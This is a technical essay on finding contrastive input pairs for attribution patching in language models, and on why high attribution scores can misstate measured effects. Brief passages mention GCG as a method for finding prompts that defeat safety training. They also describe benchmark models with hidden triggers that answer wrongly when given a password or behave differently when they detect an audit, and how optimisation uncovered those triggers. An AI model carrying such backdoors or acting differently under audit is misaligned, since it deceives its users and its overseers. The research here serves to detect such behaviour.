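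g · (a(x') − a(x)) = g · a(x') − g · a(x)

Neither g nor a(x) depends on x', so the last term is a constant. Maximising the score then means finding the input whose activation at the component has the largest projection onto g. This is activation maximisation, the search for inputs that excite a chosen unit, which researchers have applied to image classifiers for more than a decade. It needs only first derivatives. It also takes little compute, because the model has to process x' only as far as the component's layer. The later layers affect the score only through g, which can be computed with a single backward pass on x.

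An attention head's output is a vector, so g picks out one direction in it. The activation of a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature is a single number, so g is too, and only its sign affects the search. If g is positive, the highest-scoring x' is whichever input activates the neuron most. Two searches on the same neuron with different clean sentences and unrelated metrics would therefore find the same x', as long as g had the same sign and the set of inputs searched was the same. The search over x' alone thus adds no information about the neuron's effect on the output beyond what is already in g.

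A large score of either sign counts as importance, so one can search downward for a very negative score or upward for a very positive one. The two searches behave differently because many neurons and most sparse autoencoder features cannot have a negative activation. Suppose g is 0.5 and a feature's activation on x is 4. Every contrast on which the feature is inactive scores 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2, and there may be millions of them. A contrast with an activation of 10 scores 3, and one with an activation of 20 scores 8. The downward search soon reaches a minimum that many candidates share, so which one it returns depends on the constraints on the pair. The upward search can keep improving as long as it finds inputs that activate the feature more strongly, however odd they are.

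This suggests that a sensible default for an unfamiliar feature is to choose as x a sentence on which the feature is active, then look for the smallest edit that makes the feature inactive.

### When the gradient changes during the search

If x varies as well, g changes with it, and the score becomes s = g(x) · (a(x') − a(x)). Its derivative with respect to x has two parts:

∂s/∂x = (∂g/∂x)ᵀ (a(x') − a(x)) − (∂a/∂x)ᵀ g

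Because g is a derivative of the metric, ∂g/∂x contains second derivatives. They also appear when x is fixed but the method takes its gradient on the contrast run, since x' then affects g. The same happens with integrated gradients, because the points on the path depend on x'. Software can compute these terms by differentiating through the backward pass, which takes more time and memory.

The extra computation does not help in a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its inputs fall into regions within which the output is a linear function of the input. If the metric is a difference between logits, its slope is constant within each region, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the borders, where they do not exist. Take M = ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is the target and b is another component. With a at 0.3 and b at 0.2, the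 slope with respect to a is 0. Raising b to 0.9 would increase that slope to 1 and give the target credit. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero at both points, so an optimiser that relies on derivatives gets no signal to raise b.

In transformers, the second derivatives do not generally vanish, because attention multiplies activations together, normalisation divides by them, and many models use smooth functions in place of ReLU. A search can also work without second derivatives by treating g as a constant when it proposes changes to x, then recomputing the true score of each candidate before choosing one. Poor proposals then waste computation but do not make the reported scores wrong.

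On ordinary pairs, it may matter little whether the gradient comes from the clean run or the contrast run. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses each gradient in turn to trace sparse autoencoder features back to the attention heads that drive them, and finds largely the same top heads. For a search over x', however, the clean-run version is much simpler to optimise.

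### What to maximise

The raw score takes no account of what else changes. A contrast that rewrites half the sentence may raise the target's score and those of a hundred other components. One alternative is the target's share of all the absolute scores, and another is its margin over the best rival. If s_T is the target's score and s_c that of component c, these are

share = |s_T| / Σ_c |s_c|

margin = |s_T| − max |s_c| over all c other than T

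With x fixed, one backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so both objectives still need only first derivatives. The two objectives can favour quite different pairs. The table gives invented absolute scores for a target and two rivals on four candidate pairs. The last column gives the target's exact patching effect.

| Pair | Target | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Share | Margin | Exact effect |
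|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 30% | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 40% | 0.5 | 2.9 |

Pair 1 has the highest raw score, even though the target isn't its most credited component. Pair 2 has the highest share, but its scores are all close to zero. Dividing every score by a thousand doesn't change the share, so an optimiser can raise it by finding two inputs that the model treats nearly alike. The margin avoids this problem and is positive only when the target ranks first, so pair 3 does best on it. However, the margin compares the target with only one rival at a time, so lowering the top rival's score may just let the next one take its place.

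Both the share and the margin depend on which components count as rivals. Earlier components that feed the target also receive credit for the effect that passes through it. If they count as rivals, a target late in the network can never have a large share, even when it carries the whole effect. It is fairer to compare the target only with other components in its layer.

Pair 4 is the better pair by the exact effect. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats gradient scores as a first screen. A pair search can use them the same way, by collecting a few hundred high-scoring pairs and re-ranking them by the exact effect. The re-ranking takes little compute, because with a single target each pair needs only one patched run.

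One could even maximise the exact effect from the start. With x fixed, it equals M(a(x')) − M(a(x)), where M is again a function of the target's activation alone, and its derivative with respect to x' involves no second derivatives either. Each step would run x' as far as the component, insert the resulting activation into the clean run, finish that run, and backpropagate through both. Attribution patching can score every component at once, which hardly helps a search with one target but is more useful when the objective includes the rivals.

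### Constraints on the pair

Without constraints, the search may return two unrelated strings. The most important constraint is that the inputs differ in few places, like the matched pairs in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*. A search can enforce this by capping the number of changed tokens or penalizing each change.

The inputs should also have the same number of tokens. Patching copies an activation from one position in x' to the same position in x. An extra word near the start of x' would shift everything after it, so the method would compare how the model processes one word with how it processes the next. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores neurons on pairs such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", and excludes any pair with unequal token lengths. A search keeps the length constant automatically only if it swaps tokens without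 inserting or deleting any.

Fluency is harder to define. The common proxy is cross-entropy, which here means the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Gibberish has a higher cross-entropy than natural text, but a very low value often means that the text repeats itself.

Finally, the search can require a fixed change in the output, for instance that the logit difference fall by at least 3 from x to x'. This rules out pairs like the second one in the table. For methods that satisfy completeness, the target can then gain attribution only if other components in its layer lose the same amount.

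Fixing the change in output requires a metric, which is hard to choose when the component has no known task. One option is to amplify the component, note which tokens become more and less likely, and use the difference between their logits. However, some of the component's credit would then come from how the metric was chosen. Another option is to compare the model's most likely next token on x with its most likely next token on x'. This metric is less biased toward the component, but it changes whenever the most likely token on x' changes during the search, and g must then be recomputed.

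### Swapping tokens with gradients

An optimiser can change an image in tiny steps, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Most gradient methods for text build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues devised in 2023 to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, explain how it works:

1. Write each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this row by the embedding matrix gives the usual embedding, so the model behaves as before, but the objective now has a derivative with respect to every entry in the row.
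2. Run one backward pass. For each position and each token in the vocabulary, it estimates how much the objective would improve if that token stood there.
3. Pick a position at random and sample replacements from the tokens with the best estimates.
4. Run the model on each resulting prompt and keep the best one.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

Like attribution patching, the estimate in step 2 multiplies a slope by a change, and it can also be far off. Cardoso and colleagues checked it on 50 sparse autoencoder features. Among the replacements that GCG sampled, those with better estimates were hardly more likely to improve the prompt, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The estimate also tended to undervalue punctuation and formatting tokens.

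The results also depend heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to 20% of the feature's highest activation in a text dataset. Starting from model-written text gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A pair search should therefore use several starting points, and a failed run is weak evidence that no good pair exists.

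### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

GCG usually produces gibberish. Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty for it. For a prompt t, the algorithm maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t)

where f(t) is the activation of the target and λ sets the price of unnatural text. EPO keeps a small population of prompts, each with its own λ. In every round it proposes token swaps with the help of gradients, and for each λ it retains the prompt with the highest L. The result is a range of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the target weakly to strange ones that activate it strongly. To turn this into a pair search with a fixed clean input, one only has to replace f(t) with g · a(t) and restrict the edits.

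*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks for methods of this kind: 205 sparse autoencoder features to activate, 500 short stories to edit, and 10 models with hidden triggers to uncover. The paper compares only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. On a subset of examples, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of fluency.

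They also propose two variants of EPO, because a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when progress requires changing several tokens together. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist sends the current prompts to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and adds GPT-4o's rewrites to the population. EPO-Inpainting pauses every 15 rounds and freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the target most, along with a random selection of the others. A second model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text then rewrites the rest.

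On the feature tasks, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO for 60% of features, and EPO-Assist for 57%. EPO-Inpainting also reached a higher activation than the most activating examples from a large text corpus for 96.9% of features, and than prompts written by GPT-4o for 98.6%, even though GPT-4o was given both the corpus examples and a description of the feature. Some of the optimised prompts corrected the existing description. For example, one feature responded mostly to the number "1", which its published description omitted.

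The story tasks come closer to a contrastive pair. Each story has one editable sentence, which the method must rewrite so that the model rates a different final word as more likely. The original and edited stories then form a pair, and the metric is the difference between the two words' logits. In one story, Max goes hiking and ends up either "triumphant" or "injured". EPO made "injured" more likely by having him choose unsuitable gear. In another, economists judge a healthcare plan to be either "sound" or "rash". EPO inserted the word "shingles", which primes the model for "rash" as a skin condition. The output changed as required, but for a reason unrelated to the plan's merits. A pair search could use the same kind of shortcut, and its score would not reveal it.

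The success of a search for hidden triggers depends heavily on its target. Some of the models answer science questions incorrectly when the prompt contains a password. EPO, maximising the logits of incorrect answers, found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for GCG. Neither method found a two- or three-token password, probably because the objective does not improve until the prompt contains the whole password.

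Another model's trigger was any sign that someone was auditing it, and EPO failed completely when it targeted that model's output. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe to find a direction in the model's activations that signals the trigger, and had EPO maximise activation along that direction instead. The new prompts produced the hidden behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. This is encouraging for a pair search, which also targets an internal direction, but the probe had learned from examples of the trigger, and someone studying an unknown component has none.

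### Beam search followed by mutation

ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' method, does more to find good starting points. It begins with a beam search, which builds prompts token by token and keeps only the best few at each stage. New tokens come from the model's own predictions, and the search can insert them in the middle of the prompt as well as at the end. ADAPT runs several beams separately, then mutates the best prompts from each, either with gradient-guided swaps or by sampling likely tokens from the model without gradients. It always keeps the best prompt in each group, which stops near-copies of one early success from taking over. The fluency penalty starts small and grows during the run.

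Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 sparse autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each run took about 80 seconds on one GPU. ADAPT's prompt activated the feature more strongly than GCG's for 70.4% of the features, EPO's for 78.6%, and plain beam search's for 84.0%. Beam search did better than GCG in the last layers and worse in the first, and ADAPT, which combines the two, matched or beat both throughout. Plain beam search uses no gradients, so it would also work for the objectives that involve second derivatives.

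The two studies rank the older methods, GCG and EPO, differently. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features in this test, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. This seems to be mainly because most of GCG's prompts fall outside the range of fluency that Graham and colleagues accept, while Cardoso and colleagues compare activations regardless of how the text reads. Cardoso and colleagues also used GCG to improve six prompts independently and counted the best one.

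They doubt that fluency matters much for this purpose. Adding a strong fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached, and a moderate one did not make its prompts noticeably easier for human raters to interpret. Prompts with high activations were mostly interpretable anyway. The argument is weaker for a pair search, because gibberish is a poor match for an ordinary clean sentence, so comparing the two doesn't isolate anything.

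ADAPT can also search for a prompt that activates two features at once. Combining a feature for the Marvel films with one for magnets produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the films' hero Tony Stark. Some combinations failed because the features respond to mutually exclusive patterns. An objective that rewards high values for the target and low values for its rivals may likewise have no good solution if the rivals respond to the same text as the target.

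### Selecting pairs from a dataset

As published for features, GCG, EPO and ADAPT all maximise activation; ContextBench uses logits on its other tasks. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces Relevance Maximization, which instead ranks an image classifier's inputs by how much a chosen unit contributes to a given prediction. It computes this contribution for every image in a dataset using layer-wise relevance propagation, then shows the few images with the highest values. For example, one channel in the paper's network responds to fur, and the selected images are those in which it contributes most to the answer "dog". The same channel can yield a different set of images for another class. Sorting by activation would give one set for all classes, and might include images in which the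 channel is very active but contributes little to the answer.

Relevance Maximization uses single images, without a contrast. Extending it to pairs doesn't require running the model separately on each pair, even though 10,000 sentences form almost 100 million ordered pairs. The score is g · a(x') − g · a(x), so one forward and one backward pass per sentence provide every activation a and gradient g, and the remaining computation is a large number of dot products. For a single neuron, the search is simpler because the best contrast for any x is the sentence with the highest or lowest activation in the whole dataset.

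That shortcut also shows the method's weakness, which is that the selected sentence will rarely resemble x. The method works better on a dataset of near-duplicates, such as sentences built from templates, when it compares only sentences that differ by a word or two. The pairs are then natural and well matched, but the search can find a role for the component only if the templates cover that role.

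### Pairs written by language model agents

A language model can also write the inputs. Liu and colleagues built an agent that starts with a guess about what activates a feature. It writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not, measures the activations, and revises the guess. It can also insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and measure how strongly each prompt activates the feature. Any two of these prompts have the same length and differ in exactly one token, so they satisfy the first two constraints on a pair.

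Liu and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well they predict both the activating prompts and the near misses. On 100 features, descriptions based on the template probes scored 72.7% at first and 88.5% after revision, while those based on examples from a large corpus scored 82.1% and 91.4%. The agent can therefore do almost as well without scanning a corpus, which makes it practical to study a single feature.

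Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use a similar loop. For each hypothesis, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. The controls can show that a description is too broad. One feature had the label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent found that the feature depended on informal French phrasing.

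By the agent's own measures, a revised description ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, and for 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised descriptions compete with a single original, and a random ranking of five would put a revised one first 80% of the time. The individual corrections, such as the one for the French feature, are therefore better evidence than these rates that matched controls help.

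Agents write fluent text and can keep two prompts parallel in ways that are hard to express as a penalty. They have more trouble finding prompts that produce extreme activations. In ContextBench, GPT-4o's prompts beat the best corpus example for only 17.3% of features, though today's models are far stronger and may do better. A reasonable way to combine agents with gradient-guided search is to have an agent write matched pairs, score each pair with attribution patching, and pass the best ones to the search for small changes.

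### Relatives in vision

The nearest published relative of a pair search is attribution inversion, which Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, use to study what excites and what suppresses a feature in an image classifier. They begin with a natural image and compute an attribution for every unit in an earlier layer: the unit's activation times the slope of the feature with respect to it. Call the resulting list of numbers S. They then search for a new image z that maximises

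(h(z) · S) × cos(h(z), S)ᵖ

where h(z) is the list of the earlier layer's activations on z, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and p controls how much the angle matters. S stays fixed throughout, just as g does in a pair search with a fixed clean input, so first derivatives are enough. The cosine does a job similar to that of the share objective. It favours images that excite the units in the same proportions as S over images that merely excite everything.

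Hamblin and colleagues split S into its positive and negative parts and invert each separately. For a unit that detects curves, this gives one image of what excites the unit and another of what inhibits it. The search can start from noise or from the natural image itself. If it starts from the natural image, the two resulting images form something like a contrastive pair. But the target is a whole pattern of attributions rather than one component's score. The method also does not recompute attributions on the new image, so an image can match S closely even though its own attributions are quite different.

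Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, also use attribution in the search. They generate an image whose internal activations, weighted by their relevance to the target neuron, have the same distribution as those of real images that excite the neuron. Without the weights, a picture meant to show what a beak detector responds to might include grass, because birds in photographs often stand on it. A search for text could likewise require the internal activations on x' to resemble those on real text, in addition to requiring low cross-entropy.

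*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) produces pairs that look much more like the desired result. It edits a real photograph with an image generator to raise or lower one neuron's activation while keeping the main object almost unchanged. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation adds sand and lowering it removes sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changes a lot even though the crab barely changes.

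It is tempting to conclude that the neuron causes the change in confidence. But removing the sand also changes every other unit that responds to sand, and the two pictures alone cannot separate their contributions. An attribution score is an attempt to do so. To get from that score to a claim about what a component does, one has to argue in four steps:

1. The pair gives the target component a high attribution score.
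2. So patching the component on that pair changes the metric by about that much.
3. So the component does that work when the model runs normally.
4. So the component has that role in general.

The search establishes only step 1. Step 2 assumes that the terms the gradient estimate drops are small. Step 3 assumes that the patched model still behaves like the ordinary one, and step 4 assumes that the pair is typical of the inputs on which the component matters.

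## When the score is high and the measured effect is small

An attribution score can be far from the patching effect it estimates, and a function of two activations is enough to show how:

M = tanh(a) + b

Suppose the metric M is tanh(a) + b, where a and b are both 0 on the clean input, and a is 5 and b is 2 on the contrast input. At the clean point, M has a slope of 1 with respect to each of them, so attribution patching scores a at 5 and b at 2. But tanh is steep only around zero and flattens out at 1, so exact patching changes M by tanh(5), or 1.00, for a and by 2 for b. Attribution patching therefore ranks a well above b, even though b has twice the effect.

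Swapping the two inputs produces the opposite error. The slope of tanh at 5 is only about 0.0002, so a's score shrinks to about −0.001, although patching a still changes M by −1.00.

| Clean (a, b) | Contrast (a, b) | Score of a | Exact effect of a | Score of b | Exact effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (5, 2) | 5 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| (5, 2) | (0, 0) | −0.001 | −1.00 | −2 | −2 |

The scores for b are correct in both directions because M is linear in b. Integrated gradients would also score a correctly, given enough points, but attribution patching treats the slope at one end as constant all the way to the other.

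### How a search selects for error

Every attribution score is the sum of the exact effect and an error, and a search that maximises the score will raise whichever is easier to raise. Even if the errors average zero over all pairs, they will tend to be positive in the pairs that the search returns. Suppose the target component has no effect on any of 1,000 candidate pairs, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 3.2 on average, and all of it is error. With a million candidates, it will be about 4.9.

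Real effects reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the exact effects also vary from pair to pair, independently of the errors and with the same spread, the best of 1,000 scores will be about 4.6, half from the effect and half from error. If the effects vary only half as much as the errors, the effect makes up a fifth of the best score.

Ranking the components on one fixed pair selects for error too, but there the list of candidates is finite and a researcher can patch the top of it. The supply of possible sentences is practically unlimited. The errors are not random noise either. They depend on the inputs, so an optimiser can increase them step by step. In the example, keep the clean input at (0, 0) and let the search raise a on the contrast input:

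| a on the contrast input | Score | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 19.00 |

Beyond a = 2, nearly all of the gain in the score is error. A search for ever stronger activations has no natural stopping point, so it is the most likely kind to end with a high score and a small effect.

### The size of the omitted terms

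If one could tell which scores have large errors, a search could avoid them. Zhang and Wang start from the terms that attribution patching drops. In the notation used earlier, where d is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives, the exact effect minus the score is

error = ½ dᵀHd + Φ(d)

The first term measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch. Φ(d) collects everything beyond it, and its size is at most L‖d‖³/6, where L limits how fast the curvature can change along the way. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the attribution score itself:

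R = |dᵀHd| / (2 |∇M(a) · d|)

If R is close to 0, the curvature term is too small to matter. If R is around 1, the term may be as large as the estimate and could even reverse the estimate's sign. To compute R without the full matrix H, one takes the gradient, multiplies it by d, and differentiates the result, which adds a second backward pass. On Pythia-410M, a small language model, this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

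The local curvature of a neuron's activation function is easy to compute, but Zhang and Wang found that it does not identify the neurons with the worst scores. Across three model families, the curvature of the metric through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the scores with the local curvature left errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error arises in the later layers, which the patched activation still has to pass through. A pair search therefore can't certify a target in advance as safe to score by gradient, because the error also depends on the rest of the sentence, which the search can change.

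Adding ½ dᵀHd to the score gives a corrected estimate, which is good when d is small. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and correct each one separately:

estimate = Σₖ [ ∇M(aₖ) · d/K + dᵀH(aₖ)d / (2K²) ]

Here aₖ is the activation at the start of step k. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The correction was tested on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The next table gives some of the results. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

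| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 small, naming a later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
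| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On Pythia-410M, the activations moved so far that a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, most of the error remained after five steps. Ten-point integrated gradients, computed separately for each head, did no better on the models small enough to test it on.

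These percentages describe the most important heads, where errors matter more. Typical errors are much smaller. The median was between 4% and 7% for attention heads in four models, though about a third for neurons measured before their activation function. For sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2 small, on matched sentences from the indirect object task, scores correlated with exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. Attribution patching is thus nearly exact for features under favourable conditions, but a search that rewards high scores is not restricted to those conditions.

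### Where the reliability score reads zero

The second derivative of tanh is zero at a = 0, so the reliability score for a in the original example is also zero. That is the best possible score, but the estimate is five times too large. The one-step correction leaves the estimate at 5. With more steps, the correction reaches the flat part of the curve, and the estimate falls to 2.40 with two steps, 1.10 with five and 1.01 with ten. Adding the third-order term instead would make the estimate worse, because that term is −5³/3, or about −42.

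With the inputs swapped, R is 5, a clear warning. The one-step correction still barely helps, moving the estimate from −0.001 to −0.005, while five steps bring it to −0.90. R therefore flags the estimate that is far too small but not the one that is far too large.

This happens because a search for high scores favours steep slopes, and a smooth curve is steepest where its second derivative is zero. If the search can choose the clean value of a but must keep the contrast value exactly 5 higher, it will settle on a = 0, where R is zero. If it must instead keep the contrast value at 5, the highest-scoring clean value is about −0.1, where the score is 5.05 and R is 0.5, enough to raise a warning. But if the search also rejects pairs with a high R, it can move back to a = 0 and lose only 1% of the score. Filtering on R would therefore steer the search towards pairs on which the diagnostic fails.

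In a piecewise linear network with a logit difference as the metric, R is zero almost everywhere, however large the error is. For example, if M = ReLU(a), and a is 1 on the clean input and −6 on the contrast input, the score is −7 but the exact effect is −1. Zhang and Wang avoid this case by assuming a smooth metric, an assumption that is reasonable for most current language models.

The diagnostic is useful but imperfect on ordinary inputs. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. Nobody appears to have measured these rates on pairs that an optimiser chose for their high scores, and there is good reason to expect the diagnostic to do worse on them.

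The correction isn't needed for a single target, because exact patching takes only one more forward pass per pair, while five correction steps take ten backward passes. It is more useful for the other components when the objective is the target's share or margin and there are too many of them to patch, since underestimating their effects inflates both measures. For example, GPT-2 small has a head in layer 4 that detects repeated names. On the indirect object task, its exact effect is 0.765, which ranks 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

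### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Earlier work focused on scores that are too small. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes and built a corrected method, AtP*, to address them.

One cause is saturation, as in the swapped example. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each earlier position, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. These weights set how much the head reads from each position. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so a small change to a query or key hardly affects the weights. The gradient is then close to zero, even if replacing the whole vector would redirect the head to another word. AtP* recomputes the weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

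The other cause is that a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes an estimate for each, and averages the absolute values. Blocking a layer removes its part of the indirect effect, so the two effects no longer cancel. This requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

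Either mechanism can also produce scores that are too large. If the gradient understates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.19, almost double the true value. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, because they patch the top-ranked components anyway, which reveals any false positives. That is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing an important component among billions. In a pair search, false positives matter more than misses. If the search misses a good pair, there may be many others, but if it exploits an error in the estimate, it returns a false positive.

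They also found that attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on matched prompts, so a poorly matched pair doesn't by itself ruin the estimates. But cancellation depended heavily on the particular prompt pair, and averaging over many pairs reduced the benefit of correcting for it. Because a search returns individual pairs, averaging doesn't protect its results from cancellation.

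### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

In Guided-AP, a more recent method, Zhang and colleagues correct the scores without assuming where the error comes from. They patch a small sample of components exactly, measure how far off those components' scores are, and use the errors to adjust the scores of the rest. One version works on a single prompt and another on many prompts of the same kind.

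On a single prompt, the errors of different components tend to have the same sign, so the method adds the median error of a sample to every unchecked score. To draw the sample, it sorts the components by the size of their scores, divides them into eight equal groups, and samples from each. It then uses its remaining measurements to patch the components with the highest scores. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the average error on three tasks was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely into checking the highest scores.

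The sample has to include low scores. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated the shift from the highest-scoring components alone, which nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks compared with not shifting the scores. The errors of top-scoring components were a poor guide to those of the others, as expected if high scores partly reflect unusual errors.

With many prompts, the method learns a separate correction for each component, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in estimated average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the indirect object task in one of the models, however, the corrections raised the error by 52%. The method had measured each component on prompts where that component scored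 high, and Zhang and colleagues consider selection bias a likely explanation.

To apply the same idea to a pair search, one would patch the target on a random sample of candidate pairs, including low-scoring ones, and compare the effects with the scores. If high scores go with large effects throughout the sample, the gradient is a reasonable guide to the search. But a long search will soon reach scores above any in the sample, where a correction learned from ordinary pairs may not hold, so one would have to take new measurements as the search goes on.

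### How much agreement varies

How well scores match measured effects can depend on the model more than one would guess. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both take camera images and a written instruction, and a separate action module turns these into movements. The contrast inputs changed only the instruction, using synonyms, more general words, reversed directions such as "right" for "left", objects not in the scene, or no instruction. The metric was the error of the predicted movement, and the components were the attention outputs of whole layers in the action module.

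The correlation between the attribution scores and the exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were similar, at 0.972 and 0.097, so the scores for π0.5 did not put the layers in even roughly the right order.

Reversing the direction in the instruction caused the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers the scores were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching showed negative effects of up to about −0.35. This change also had the largest positive scores overall of any change to the instruction, so a search for high scores would have tended to select the contrast with the sign errors. Excluding it raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation.

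The cause is unclear. The two models feed the instruction into the action module differently, but they also differ in other ways. Whole layers are large components, and Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates to work better on small ones, but scores still agreed well with exact effects in GR00T N1.7. Before starting a search on a new model, it is practical to compare scores with exact effects on a few dozen ordinary pairs.

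A high score can come with a small measured effect even when no gradient estimate has failed, because the score may measure something else. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which rate the answers of language models. The library measures how much each attention or MLP block adds directly to the final rating, and this measure does not estimate the effect of a patch. In one model, the MLP blocks of the last three layers had the largest contributions on a test of helpfulness, up to 5.60, yet almost no effect when patched. The first MLP block had the largest patching effect, 30.31. Direct contributions leave out whatever a block does through later layers, so they miss most of what an early block does. A late block may add the same amount on both inputs, so that swapping its activation changes nothing.

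Exact effects are also limited, because the separate effects of two components need not add up to their joint effect. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), patching two MLP layers of GPT-2 small together changed the metric by more than the sum of their separate effects in some cases and by less in others. Attribution scores are additive, so they cannot reflect such interactions. For example, if M = tanh(a + c) and both activations move from 0 to 5, the scores are 5 and 5, for a total of 10, but patching either activation or both changes M by only 1.00. An objective based on the target's share of all scores therefore relies on a total that may have little relation to the actual change in the output.

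### Credit from overlapping features

A score can be misleading even when the gradient estimate is perfectly accurate. Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once, but an active feature also disturbs the units that represent others. The network has to cancel this interference somewhere.

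Hamblin and colleagues, who introduced attribution inversion, trained networks with one hidden layer of 12, 10, 8 or 6 units to output the absolute values of six independent inputs. Twelve units are enough to do this exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two units per input. The researchers switched on one input at a time and attributed each output to the hidden units by multiplying activation by slope. With 12 units, only the active input's output received any attribution. With fewer units, the other five outputs also received large positive and negative attributions, although the active input was irrelevant to them. These networks still gave roughly the right answers because the positive and negative attributions offset each other.

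A pair search can produce the same pattern. Suppose the metric is a feature equal to the difference of two hidden units, h₁ − h₂, and an unrelated word raises both units from 0 to 4. If the clean sentence contains the word and the contrast sentence omits it, the scores are −4 for h₁ and 4 for h₂. Patching either unit alone changes the metric by exactly its score, since the metric is linear. But removing the word changes both units, so the two effects cancel and the feature stays the same. Requiring a minimum change in the metric would exclude this pair, but not one whose edit also alters something relevant to the feature.

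Full-sized networks show signs of the same thing. Hamblin and colleagues took 20 random units from each layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and collected the images with the largest attributions for each unit. Units shared more of these images in deeper layers, whereas the images that activated the units most strongly were nearly all different in every layer. One would expect this if certain images contain features that interfere with many others, but it doesn't prove that superposition is the cause.

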